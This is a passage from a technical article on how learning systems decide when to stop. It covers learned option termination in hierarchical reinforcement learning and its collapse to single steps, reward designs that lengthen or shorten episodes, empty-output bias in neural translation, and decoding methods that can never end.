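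The guarantee that choosing at every step is best holds for hierarchies with two levels, but for deeper ones only under an extra condition. In a deeper hierarchy, a middle policy may have been trained on its own reward, and Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which letting a higher level choose again then makes the overall result worse.

### Ending a part and ending the whole

Stopping an option too early is a much smaller mistake than stopping a whole task too early, because the agent can choose again after an option ends but not after the episode ends. If the hallway option ended after two steps, the robot could choose it again and lose nothing, but if the robot ended the episode there, it would never reach the sink.

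The two decisions also require different comparisons. The value of choosing afresh includes everything the agent can still do, even resuming the option it has just interrupted, whereas the payoff for ending an episode includes no later chance to correct a mistake. A designer could add the stop action as a one-step option, and the interruption theorem would then apply to it. But the agent would need the correct value of stopping in each state. That value depends on whether the task is complete, so an agent that can't tell whether it has finished doesn't have it.

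In the four-rooms and landmark experiments, the environment ended the episode once the agent reached the goal. The agents had to decide when to switch behaviours but never had to declare the task complete, so the experiments did not test that ability.

The mathematics of ending an option can still resemble that of ending a whole task. *Principled Option Learning in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats an option as a small episode that the agent ends with a halting action. The agent weighs the cost of reaching a state against how good it is to halt there. A house seller similarly weighs the cost of waiting against the offer in hand, but has no next option to choose after selling.

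### What the designer still has to supply

The framework describes how to use options, but somebody has to decide which options the agent should have and where they should end. Sutton and colleagues showed how an agent can learn an option's policy once a designer has chosen its end states and scored how desirable it is to end in each. For a doorway option, they gave the target doorway a 1 and the room's other doorway a 0. The agent moved randomly around the grid and learned from those moves how to reach each target. They took these subgoals as given and left open where subgoals should come from.

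More than two decades later, Wan and colleagues still assumed a fixed set of options and described finding good ones as one of the framework's most important challenges. Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what makes a good set. A poor choice can rule out the best behaviour. In their example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail at a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. The robot may be able to interrupt the skill, but it would still lack the movement needed to open the door.

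*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ties the ending of each option more closely to the main task. An option collects the task's ordinary rewards while it runs. When it stops, the state's estimated value for the main task also counts, along with a bonus if a chosen feature of the state is high, such as one indicating a particular hallway. Including the estimated value discourages stopping in states that have the feature but are otherwise bad. This method still requires a choice of features, whereas option-critic learns the termination function by gradient from the main task's reward.

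## Learning when an option should end, and why learned options shrink to single steps

A designer who knows a building can write an option that ends at a doorway. In an unfamiliar environment, nobody knows in advance where options can usefully end, so researchers have tried to make agents learn this. *Optimal policy switching algorithms for reinforcement learning* (Comanici and Precup, 2010) took up the problem. According to Bacon and colleagues, its method adjusted only the endings of options, not their policies. The probability of ending depended on a running total of what the agent had observed since the option began, and the method changed that probability by gradient, in small steps towards better performance.

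Option-critic learns each option's policy and ending condition, along with the higher-level policy, all at once from the main task's reward. The designer chooses only the number of options. The critic, which estimates values, learns faster than the other parts so that they have usable estimates.

### The termination gradient

Suppose the agent arrives in state s while option o is running, and the option ends there with probability β. Continuing is worth Q(s, o) and choosing afresh is worth V(s), so the value on arrival is

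U(s, o) = (1 − β) Q(s, o) + β V(s)

Slightly raising β, the chance that the option ends, changes this value in proportion to V(s) − Q(s, o). Bacon and colleagues call the negative of this difference, A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s), the option's advantage. Raising β therefore increases the value where the advantage is negative and decreases it where the advantage is positive.

A change to the termination function can affect many states that the agent passes through later. The termination gradient theorem shows that the total effect is the sum of the local ones:

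∂J/∂ϑ = −Σ μ(s, o) · ∂β(s)/∂ϑ · A(s, o)

J is the expected return (the total discounted reward), ϑ is the set of adjustable numbers in the termination function, and the sum runs over all pairs of states and options. The weight μ(s, o) reflects how often the agent arrives in s with o running, with later arrivals counting for less. Training makes an option more likely to end in states where continuing it is worth less than choosing again. The interruption rule makes the same comparison but ends the option outright, whereas the gradient changes the probability of ending a little at a time.

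Termination functions usually turn some number x into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A probability of 0.2 corresponds to x = −1.39, where the slope of the sigmoid is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the advantage is −1 and the learning rate is 1, one update raises x by 0.16 to −1.23, and the probability of ending becomes about 0.23. An advantage of +1 would lower it to about 0.18 instead. After twenty updates with an advantage of −1, the probability is above 0.9.

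For the robot whose hallway option ran past the kitchen, the advantage was zero at every step before the kitchen door and −12 at the door. Training would leave the option's probability of ending unchanged before the door and raise it at the door, although nobody had marked the door as a place to stop.

### Endings near the doorways

Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-rooms grid. The goal was in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. A third of the agent's moves failed and took it to a random neighbouring cell. On average over 350 runs, option-critic learned the original task about as quickly as two methods without options, and it recovered faster than they did after the goal moved.

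With four or eight options, the learned options were more likely to end near the doorways, where Sutton and colleagues had placed the endings by hand. The agent seemed to have found the structure of the building and to be using it.

### Why the endings spread to every step

Options tended to get shorter with longer training or on larger problems. Bacon and colleagues noticed this in their experiments on Atari games. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found that without a countermeasure, the probability of ending an option rose quickly to 100%, so every option lasted a single step.

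Learned options shrink partly because of how V is defined. In the usual implementation, V(s) is the value of the best option in s, so the current option's advantage is zero if it is the best and negative otherwise. Training can therefore raise the probability of ending the option but not lower it.

Errors in the estimated values make this worse. Suppose two options are each worth 10. If the estimate for the running option is 9.8 and the estimate for the other is 10.1, the advantage is −0.3 and the probability of ending goes up. If the errors are reversed, the advantage is zero and the probability doesn't change. Over many updates the option becomes almost certain to end, although switching gains nothing. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, also point to noisy value estimates as a cause of the collapse.

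The other cause is that short options do not reduce the best achievable reward. Bacon and colleagues point out that an agent that picks a single action at every step can, in theory, solve any task of this kind. Maximizing reward therefore gives the agent no reason to keep its options long, even though short options lose the intended benefits, such as faster planning and behaviours the agent can reuse in other tasks.

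Training can also cause the opposite failure, in which an option rarely or never ends. If V(s) is an average over the options that the higher-level policy might pick, including poor ones picked at random, then the best option has a positive advantage and training makes it less likely to end. In *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020) trained a version of option-critic with four options in a four-rooms grid. One of the four learned to end nowhere in the grid, which they attributed to positive advantages. If such an option takes over the whole task, the agent just follows a single ordinary policy.

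### Charging the agent for each ending

Harb and colleagues countered the collapse with a deliberation cost, a small penalty η that the agent incurs whenever an option ends. They reasoned that choosing an option takes computation, while following one already chosen takes very little. An option that ends after every step incurs the full penalty at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an option with a 90% chance of continuing at each step incurs only about a ninth as much per step.

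In the termination gradient, the penalty adds a margin to the advantage, so A(s, o) becomes A(s, o) + η. The table shows the effect of a penalty of 0.02.

| Option now running | Advantage | Advantage plus cost | Probability of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best option | 0 | +0.02 | falls, instead of staying the same |
| 0.01 worse than the best | −0.01 | +0.01 | falls, instead of rising |
| 0.05 worse than the best | −0.05 | −0.03 | rises, but more slowly |

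Adding a margin makes the best option's advantage positive instead of zero, so training can lower its probability of ending. An option slightly worse than the best also continues, which protects it against small errors in the estimated values. Bacon and colleagues had already used a margin of 0.01 in their Atari experiments. Harb and colleagues interpreted the margin as a cost and tested a range of sizes.

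On Atari games, raising the penalty for ending an option quickly lowered the average probability of ending. In Amidar, the player tries to cover as much of a grid-like board as possible while avoiding enemies. With the penalty, options ended at certain intersections, where the player has to choose a direction, instead of everywhere.

The effect on scores was less consistent. Harb and colleagues tried two versions of the cost. One counted only the penalty for the current ending, and the other also counted the penalties for later endings. The table shows some of their results.

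| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.02, this ending only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03, this ending only | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.01, with later endings | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| 0.025, with later endings | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

A penalty of 0.02 for ending the current option raised the score in all four games, more than sevenfold in Hero. But a penalty of 0.01 that also counted later endings gave lower scores than no penalty in three of the four games. The best setting also differed between Asterix and Hero.

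Part of the difficulty is that the cost's effect depends on the scale of the values it is added to. A penalty of 0.02 is large in a game where the options' values differ by 0.01 and negligible where they differ by 10. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) had this problem with simulated walking robots in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*. Using two options with a deliberation cost improved learning on most of their tasks, but raising the cost did not reliably improve it further, and they had to set the cost by hand. They suggested that the agent should learn the cost as well.

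Researchers set the deliberation cost in these experiments to whatever number produces good scores or sensible-looking options, so the designer still partly decides when an option ends. They cannot look up the right value, as a house seller can find out what another day of waiting costs, because the games do not penalize the agent for thinking.

The same experiments with walking robots suggest that the task also matters. On the standard tasks, which require one steady gait, the agent used one option to gain momentum at the start and never returned to it. When the researchers put slippery blocks in the path of a one-legged robot, only the agent with options learned to get past them. It hopped with one option when no block was near and used both to cross a block.

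### Ending where the outcome is predictable

Harutyunyan and colleagues stopped using the task's reward to learn when an option should end. Their termination critic still trains each option's policy on reward, but it trains the termination condition to make the option's final state predictable. On this view, a good option is one the agent can summarize by where it ends, such as at the east doorway.

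Entropy measures how unpredictable an option's final state is. It is zero if the option always ends in the same state and grows as the endings spread out. An option that ends half the time in each of two doorways has an entropy of one bit. If an option is equally likely to start in any of a grid's 104 cells and ends immediately, its entropy is 6.7 bits. An objective that favors low entropy therefore penalizes ending at every step, whereas the task's reward does not.

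This depends on measuring the final states across all starting points together. An option that ends immediately has a perfectly predictable outcome from any single starting cell, so an objective that treated each start separately would reward options for shrinking to single steps, which it was supposed to prevent.

To learn when an option should end, the agent learns a model of where the option is likely to end from each state. It uses the model to estimate how changing the probability of ending in one state would alter the whole distribution of final states. Training then makes the option more likely to end in states where it already tends to end, and less likely to end elsewhere. The objective doesn't specify which state the option should end in. In a three-state test, the endings concentrated in the state the agent visited most, as long as the probability of ending there didn't start too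 low.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared this method with option-critic plus a deliberation cost in the four-rooms grid, which both agents saw as an image from above. The goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes. The higher-level values depended on the goal's position, but the options did not, so a useful option had to work for several goals.

The termination critic usually learned to end options in small, distinct regions, though not always in a single one. Even with the deliberation cost, option-critic tended to learn options that always ended or never did. The termination critic also learned the task better on average across the settings tested.

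They then tested whether predictable endings help with planning. They built sets of four options by hand, varied how tightly the endings clustered around a target, and ran ten rounds of planning for every possible goal. Sets with more predictable endings generally gave better plans. The termination critic's learned options did about as well as the better sets with randomly chosen targets, a modest success because choosing targets at random requires no learning. Option-critic's learned options were only slightly better than single actions.

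The method also assumes that every option eventually ends. An option that never ends has no final state, so under a carelessly defined objective it could avoid the penalty for unpredictable final states. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see this happen in their experiments, but they left open how to prevent it in general.

An option can also end predictably without completing its task. For example, an option for reaching the kitchen might always end in the pantry. The higher-level policy may be able to use it, but the option's ending doesn't indicate whether the robot has finished anything.

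Kanagawa and Kaneko changed the objective so that options that started in the same place would end in different places. They tested it in a four-rooms grid with two nearby goals worth 1 point each and a distant one worth 2. Their agent found the distant goal in most of ten trials, while option-critic found it occasionally and an agent without options never did. Diverse endings can therefore help an agent explore, but this objective also measures where options end rather than whether part of the task is done.

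### Whether the collapse is solved

As of late 2026, the problem of learned options shrinking to single steps has not been solved. In their 2025 overview, Klissarov and colleagues describe both this failure and the opposite one, in which a single option runs for the whole of every episode, and they call more general solutions an open area of research. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) also describes both failures and links them to badly chosen training settings. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026), which proposes adaptive switching costs, still lists options that end at nearly every step as a possible result of option-critic training.

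A more basic question is whether the learned endings ever helped. In *When Do Options Help?*, a different paper from their study of interruption, Liu and Jing (2026) returned to the four-rooms grid and forced every option to end after one step. If option-critic succeeded because its options lasted many steps, this should have made it fail. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when the agent lost one point per step and episodes stopped at 1,000 steps.

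| Number of options | Learned endings | Ending at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

More options helped a great deal, but the learned endings made almost no difference. With the original reward, which the agent received only at the goal, learned endings reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased it by 11% to 37% with eight.

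Liu and Jing also proved that if the higher-level policy and the decision to end an option use the same values, and V is the value of the best option, then training moves towards a rule that ends every option at every step. Learning that rule adds nothing beyond choosing an option again at every step.

The rule can do harm if the agent explores when choosing an option but not when deciding whether to end it. The agent may need to try an option that currently looks worse, but it never does because the running option looks better and so doesn't end. In one constructed example, the lost reward grows linearly with the length of training, but only logarithmically if options end at every step. In another example, the rule helps because it keeps the agent from trying an option that really is worse. The proof therefore shows only that an agent trained on reward alone can't rely on learned endings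 for an improvement, not that they are always harmful.

They attribute the benefit of extra options to a fault in how the options' policies learn. Under the original settings, the algorithm multiplies each advantage by 250 before it affects the choice of action. With four equally likely actions, an advantage of 0.032 pushes one action's probability above 0.999. The agent then almost never tries the other three in that state, so it can't discover that one of them is better. Early value estimates are close to arbitrary, so the actions the agent gets stuck on are too.

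A typical option was stuck on a bad action in about 60% of states, however many options there were. But the extra options served as backups, because the chance that every option was stuck in the same state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

Liu and Jing tested this by making agents take a random action 10% of the time during the second half of training, then measuring them without the random actions. Agents with one option needed 55.4 steps on average, down from 306.7, and all 350 matched runs improved. Agents with eight options, trained without this change, needed 56.4 steps.

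A single option with better exploration did as well as eight, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation of the four-rooms result. It's still unclear whether learned endings help elsewhere, because the grid is small and learned endings had no consistent effect in two versions with continuous movement and neural networks. The theory also covers only endings trained to maximize reward, so it doesn't apply to the termination critic.

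### When the reward itself makes episodes longer or shorter

Designers add a deliberation cost to make ending an option less attractive. Rewards can similarly make ending a whole episode more or less attractive, often without the designer intending it.

The household robot gets 20 points for stopping at the sink. Suppose the designer also gives it a small reward r for every step, perhaps for not bumping into anything, and uses a discount factor of 0.99. Wandering forever is then worth r/(1 − 0.99), or 100r. If r is more than 0.2, the robot does better to walk past the sink and keep collecting the step reward. A penalty for every step has the opposite effect, and can make it best for a distant robot to stop in the hallway. In both cases the robot correctly judges whether it has arrived, but the reward favours the wrong decision, so a better camera would not help.

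Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for every step it stays upright. In one setting, without discounting or information about the remaining time, the agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

An agent that does know its time limit can put off an ending until the last moment. In another of their examples, a jump earns one point but leads into a trap where the agent loses a point on every later step, so the best plan is to jump on the final step. A Hopper agent that knew the remaining time did something similar. It threw itself forward just before the limit to gain extra distance, and the episode ended before it could fall.

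If the real task has no time limit but the training episodes do, an agent can wrongly learn that rewards stop at the limit. Pardo and colleagues corrected this by treating the time limit as a truncation, after which rewards could have continued. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

The same bias can arise in imitation learning, even when nobody writes a reward for each step. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. It outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher when a step looks more like the expert's, and the agent receives a reward based on D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that two common formulas for this reward have opposite effects on episode length.

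The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, and the reward after an episode ends is implicitly zero, so the agent gains by staying in the episode. With log D, which is never positive, it gains by leaving. At D = 0.5, where the discriminator can't tell the agent's behavior from the expert's, the formulas give +0.69 and −0.69 per step.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the positive case with three states, which could be the hallway, the kitchen and the sink. The expert walks from the hallway to the kitchen and then to the sink. A second route returns to the hallway once before going through the kitchen again to the sink. The discriminator gives the step backwards almost no reward, because the expert never took it, but the robot collects the kitchen reward twice. With rewards of 0.69 for entering the kitchen and 1.10 for reaching the sink, and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted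 reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the robot repeats part of the demonstration and delays finishing it.

A positive reward can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a Hopper agent an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same reward. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. Hopper's episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent could collect more reward by staying upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

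Some methods use a reward formula that can give positive or negative values. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

Their remedy is to learn what the end of an episode is worth instead of assuming it is worth zero. They add an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state from the expert's episodes and the agent's. If the expert's episodes end, then ending can earn a reward too. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks from the human demonstrations.

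*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out a limit of this remedy that matters for any agent with a stop action. An episode may have several possible endings, only some of which complete the task. A robot that stops at the sink and one that stops in the hallway enter the same artificial state and receive the same reward there.

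## Neural translation: why the best-scoring output was often empty

A reward that is negative at every step gives an agent a reason to end its episode early. Researchers found a similar effect in machine translation systems that used no rewards. These systems ranked possible translations by probability, which falls with every word added, and the highest-ranked translation was often empty.

### Writing a translation one token at a time

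The systems were encoder-decoder networks. The encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, which the decoder uses to write the translation in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the source sentence and the tokens written so far. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the translation as complete. It works like a stop action listed among an agent's other actions.

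The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. Researchers usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead. Each logarithm is negative, so each token lowers the total, and the most probable translation has the total closest to zero.

No system can check every translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial translations, called the beam size. At each step, it extends each one with every possible token and keeps the best results. A translation that has ended remains a candidate with its score unchanged, and the search stops when the best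 candidate has ended.

### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne devised a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. It starts with the beam-search result's score as the score to beat, then builds one translation at a time, token by token. Because each extra token lowers the score, the search can abandon a partial translation and all its continuations once it scores below the best complete one so far. It tries the end token first at every point, which often raises the score to beat early in the search. The method is too slow for everyday translation.

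They ran it on WMT15, a standard English-German test set of 2,169 sentences, using a Transformer, the type of network that also underlies most current language models. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
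| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

In the main experiment, the most probable translation was empty for more than half the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Beam search produced good translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones. With a larger, highly tuned Transformer, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences.

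Banning the empty translation did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the best-scoring translations were still less than half the source's length. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example from a Chinese-English network, in which the source is a headline about a bomb that killed four people in a Thai tourist area. The empty translation scores −7.91, "Four people died" scores −9.22, and a full translation of twelve tokens scores −9.60, so even with the empty translation banned, the three-word translation would score higher than the full one.

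The network was much better at ranking translations of the same length than translations of different lengths. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the output at the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences (about half the test set).

### Twelve good tokens against an empty output

In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) illustrate the problem using the sentence "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", which their network splits into twelve tokens. The empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, or about one chance in 24,000.

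Suppose the network gives each of the twelve correct tokens a probability of 0.4. That is high when several wordings are possible, and it may well be the highest probability at every step. The logarithm of 0.4 is −0.92, so the twelve tokens add up to −11.0, or about one chance in 60,000, and the empty translation scores higher. An eleven-token translation would have scored −10.08, just above the empty one. Even if every probability were 0.5, the longest translation to outscore the empty one would have fourteen tokens.

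If a network assigns each token of a forty-token translation a probability of 0.4, that translation outranks the empty one only if the end token's probability at the first step is below about one in eight quadrillion. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation falls as source sentences get longer, but not nearly fast enough.

### Why a wider beam made translations worse

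In the rowing example, the end token ranks 622nd among the possible first tokens. A beam of 10 therefore drops the empty translation at the first step, when the other translations are only one token long and have lost little probability. A beam of 1,000 keeps the empty translation, whose score stays at −10.1 while the others' scores fall. By the third token, the correct translation scores lower than the empty one.

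When Murray and Chiang widened the beam from 10 to 1,000 in a Russian-English system, BLEU on the whole test set fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. On sentences of up to ten words, BLEU fell by less than two points, which supports their view that length causes the drop.

### Are the probabilities at each step to blame?

One explanation is local normalization, which requires the network's probabilities to sum to one at each step rather than once over all complete outputs. *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* (Sountsov and Sarawagi, 2016) studied its effects in networks that suggest chat replies.

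Suppose the correct reply has ten tokens and a wrong one has a single token. Training makes each correct token more probable than the alternatives at its position. The two replies are compared directly only at the first position, and once the correct token is clearly more probable there, further training does little to widen the gap. The other nine tokens still lower the correct reply's total score, so the wrong reply can score higher overall even though its first token is less probable. This pattern accounted for 27% of the network's errors on Reddit comments and 21% on film subtitles.

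Sountsov and Sarawagi also trained a network on artificial data in which the best long sequence was always more probable than the short one. The network learned this when trained without a penalty on large parameters. With a moderate penalty, a common safeguard against overfitting, it could not separate sequences of more than two tokens from the short one. Local normalization therefore makes the ranking of long outputs fragile, although it does not make the error inevitable.

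Murray and Chiang describe the problem as label bias. If a network overestimates the probability of a beginning, later words can't correct the error, because the probabilities of all the possible continuations must sum to one. In their toy example, a system translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word. Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. The 0.6 is split equally among "a helicopter", "a chopper" and "a whirlybird", but "an" can only be followed by "autogyro", so "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.4 and scores highest. An end token is an extreme case because nothing can follow it.

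Eikema and Aziz (2020) object in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that label bias in the strict sense arises only when a network predicts output before reading the whole input. A translation network reads the full sentence first, so it could in principle learn the right probabilities. Sountsov and Sarawagi had made the same point. Murray and Chiang's test is also inconclusive. They expected the bias to be worse with less training data, but widening the beam from 10 to 150 lowered BLEU by 2.4 points with all the data, 3.6 with half and 1.9 with a tenth.

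### One end token for every length

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) found two reasons why training had not made empty translations far less probable, even though the training data contained none.

One cause is label smoothing, a popular technique that trains the network to give the correct token a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. In one German-English system, it lowered the average score of a correct token from −0.40 to −0.51, which lowers the total for a 20-token translation from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation's score fell only from −8.94 to −9.41, so it now scored higher than the 20-token translation. But label smoothing can't be the main cause, because 43% of outputs were still empty without it, compared with 52.5% with it.

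The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same token, whatever its length. Training the network to end sentences after 15 or 20 tokens also makes the end token slightly more probable at every other position, including the start. When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end token, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the score of the empty translation fell from −9.41 to −30.7.

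This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes, because changing the end token almost eliminated empty outputs. However, the translations were still only 74% as long as the human ones.

### Is the most probable translation the right target?

Eikema and Aziz argue that the mistake is looking for the single most probable translation. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every real sequence has around 60. Similarly, a network may spread its probability over thousands of good wordings, so that each is less probable than the single empty output.

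They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence according to the network's probabilities. Across six language directions, between 3% and 33% of test sentences got at least one empty translation, and those sentences got about one each in the 1,000 draws. On held-out training data, the random translations were roughly as long as human ones, whereas beam search usually produced shorter ones. The network had therefore learned about length reasonably well, but this didn't show in translations found by searching for the highest probability.

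Eikema and Aziz tried a different rule, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws 30 random translations and returns the one most similar, on average, to all of them. An empty translation is unlikely to be chosen because it resembles almost none of the others. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, this rule beat beam search by 26.0 to 24.3 for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data was scarce, but beam search won by 37.1 to 34.4 for German.

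Yoshida and colleagues add that even a perfectly trained network could rank a bad output first. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and one of ten bad outputs sometimes replaces the right answer in the training data, a good translation ranks first until a third of the data is bad. If a text has 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, as a scientific abstract might, one bad example in about 10²⁹ is enough to put a bad output first.

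These accounts are compatible. The shared end token helps explain why an empty translation has any noticeable probability. Because the many good wordings split the probability among them, even a small probability is enough to rank the empty translation first.

### Correcting the score for length

Length normalization divides a translation's score by its number of tokens. The twelve-token translation then scores −0.92, while the empty one stays at −10.1 because the end token is its only token. A word reward instead adds a fixed amount for each token. A reward of 0.6 raises the twelve-token translation's score from −11.0 to −3.8. Like the deliberation cost for options, the reward makes ending less attractive.

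Murray and Chiang learned the size of the reward after training the network. They used the network to translate about 1,000 sentences, raised the reward if the output was shorter than the human translations, lowered it if the output was longer, and repeated this until the reward stopped changing much. The table shows BLEU scores for their Russian-English system.

| Correction | Beam of 10 | Beam of 150 | Beam of 1,000 |
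|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Length normalization | 26.2 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Learned word reward | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 |

Both corrections removed nearly all the damage from wide beams and improved results with narrow ones. But the right reward varied so much that each system needs its own. With a beam of 10, it was 1.20 for French to English and 0.35 for English to French.

Correcting for length doesn't fix the other errors in the network's ranking. With length normalization, Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search produced translations of about the right length, but it scored 36.4 BLEU, while plain beam search with a beam of 10 scored 37.0. In Sountsov and Sarawagi's chat experiments, normalization favoured longer replies but made the system less accurate on short ones.

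### What changed with large language models

The translation results above date mostly from 2016 to 2020 and come from networks trained only to translate. *Salute the Classic* (2024) describes tests with Llama 2, a large language model adapted for German-English translation. Wider beams raised its BLEU score and barely changed its score on a measure of meaning, so the beam problem may not apply to such models.

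Current practice also avoids the conditions that exposed the problem. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), beams of 2 to 5 are usually enough, and random sampling is now more common for open-ended text. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) tested beams only up to 7 because of the earlier findings. About half of 124 target languages benefited from the wider beams in that range.

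The empty output can still be the most probable one, even if ordinary decoding rarely finds it. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompts for which LLaMA's most probable response was empty tended to be open-ended, while most of the others had a single factual answer.

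Near-empty replies have returned in ordinary use with diffusion language models, which start from a fixed number of blank positions and can fill them in any order. *Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to training data that uses the end token both to mark the end of a reply and to fill the unused positions after it. The model learns that late positions almost always contain end tokens, so it fills those positions with end tokens first, and each one makes another more likely just before it. With 1,024 positions available, a model trained this way averaged 1.4 tokens per problem on a mathematics benchmark and solved 0.9% of the problems. When Kim and colleagues used a single end token and filled the remaining positions with a repeating cycle of seven other tokens, the average reply grew to 286 tokens and accuracy rose to 34.3%.

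*VoidPadding* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) banned the end token altogether in a similar model. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 28.4% to 70.7%, although it often repeated its answers because it could no longer stop. It could already solve many of these problems, but it had been ending its replies before writing the solutions.

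## Sequence models that do not end, or end at the wrong length

A language model can also fail by never ending its output. This can happen even if the model gives the end token a reasonable probability at every step, because a separate procedure chooses which token to write.

### How a decoding method can shut out the end token

Sampling from a model's full probability distribution occasionally produces a very unlikely token, so most decoding methods consider only the more probable ones. Greedy search always picks the most probable token. Top-k sampling samples from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling samples from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, such as 20%.

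Suppose the end token has a probability of 1% at every step. If tokens are sampled from the full vocabulary, the chance that the output continues past 1,000 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, and an endless output has probability zero. But if two other tokens are always more probable, top-2 sampling discards the end token every time, and the output never ends.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that every method that discards tokens in this way can run forever on some networks. If the numbers inside a network stay within fixed bounds, as they do in many practical designs, the end token's probability can't fall below some positive minimum, so sampling from all the tokens ends with probability one. But they constructed a network of this kind in which the end token is always the least likely,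 so a method that discards even that one token at each step never stops.

The proof shows only that such networks exist. To test whether trained networks do this, Welleck and colleagues gave them the first ten tokens of sentences from Wikipedia and let them continue. They counted an output as non-terminating if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. They used a simple recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from each token to the next, and an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer.

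| Decoding method | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy search | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam of 2 | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam of 4 | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Top-2 sampling | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nucleus sampling (20%) | 0.06% | 0.13% |

Greedy search did worst because it ends only when the end token is the most probable next token. With GPT-2, a larger language model, 37.9% of greedy search outputs had not ended by the limit. That limit was only 500 tokens, so some of them might have ended later.

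### Guaranteeing an end

The simplest fix is to include the end token among the tokens that can be sampled at every step. The output then ends eventually, although it may repeat itself for a while first. This doesn't help greedy search, which always picks the most likely token.

Welleck and colleagues therefore also changed the model. In their self-terminating version, the end token's probability at step t is

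1 − s₁ × s₂ × … × sₜ

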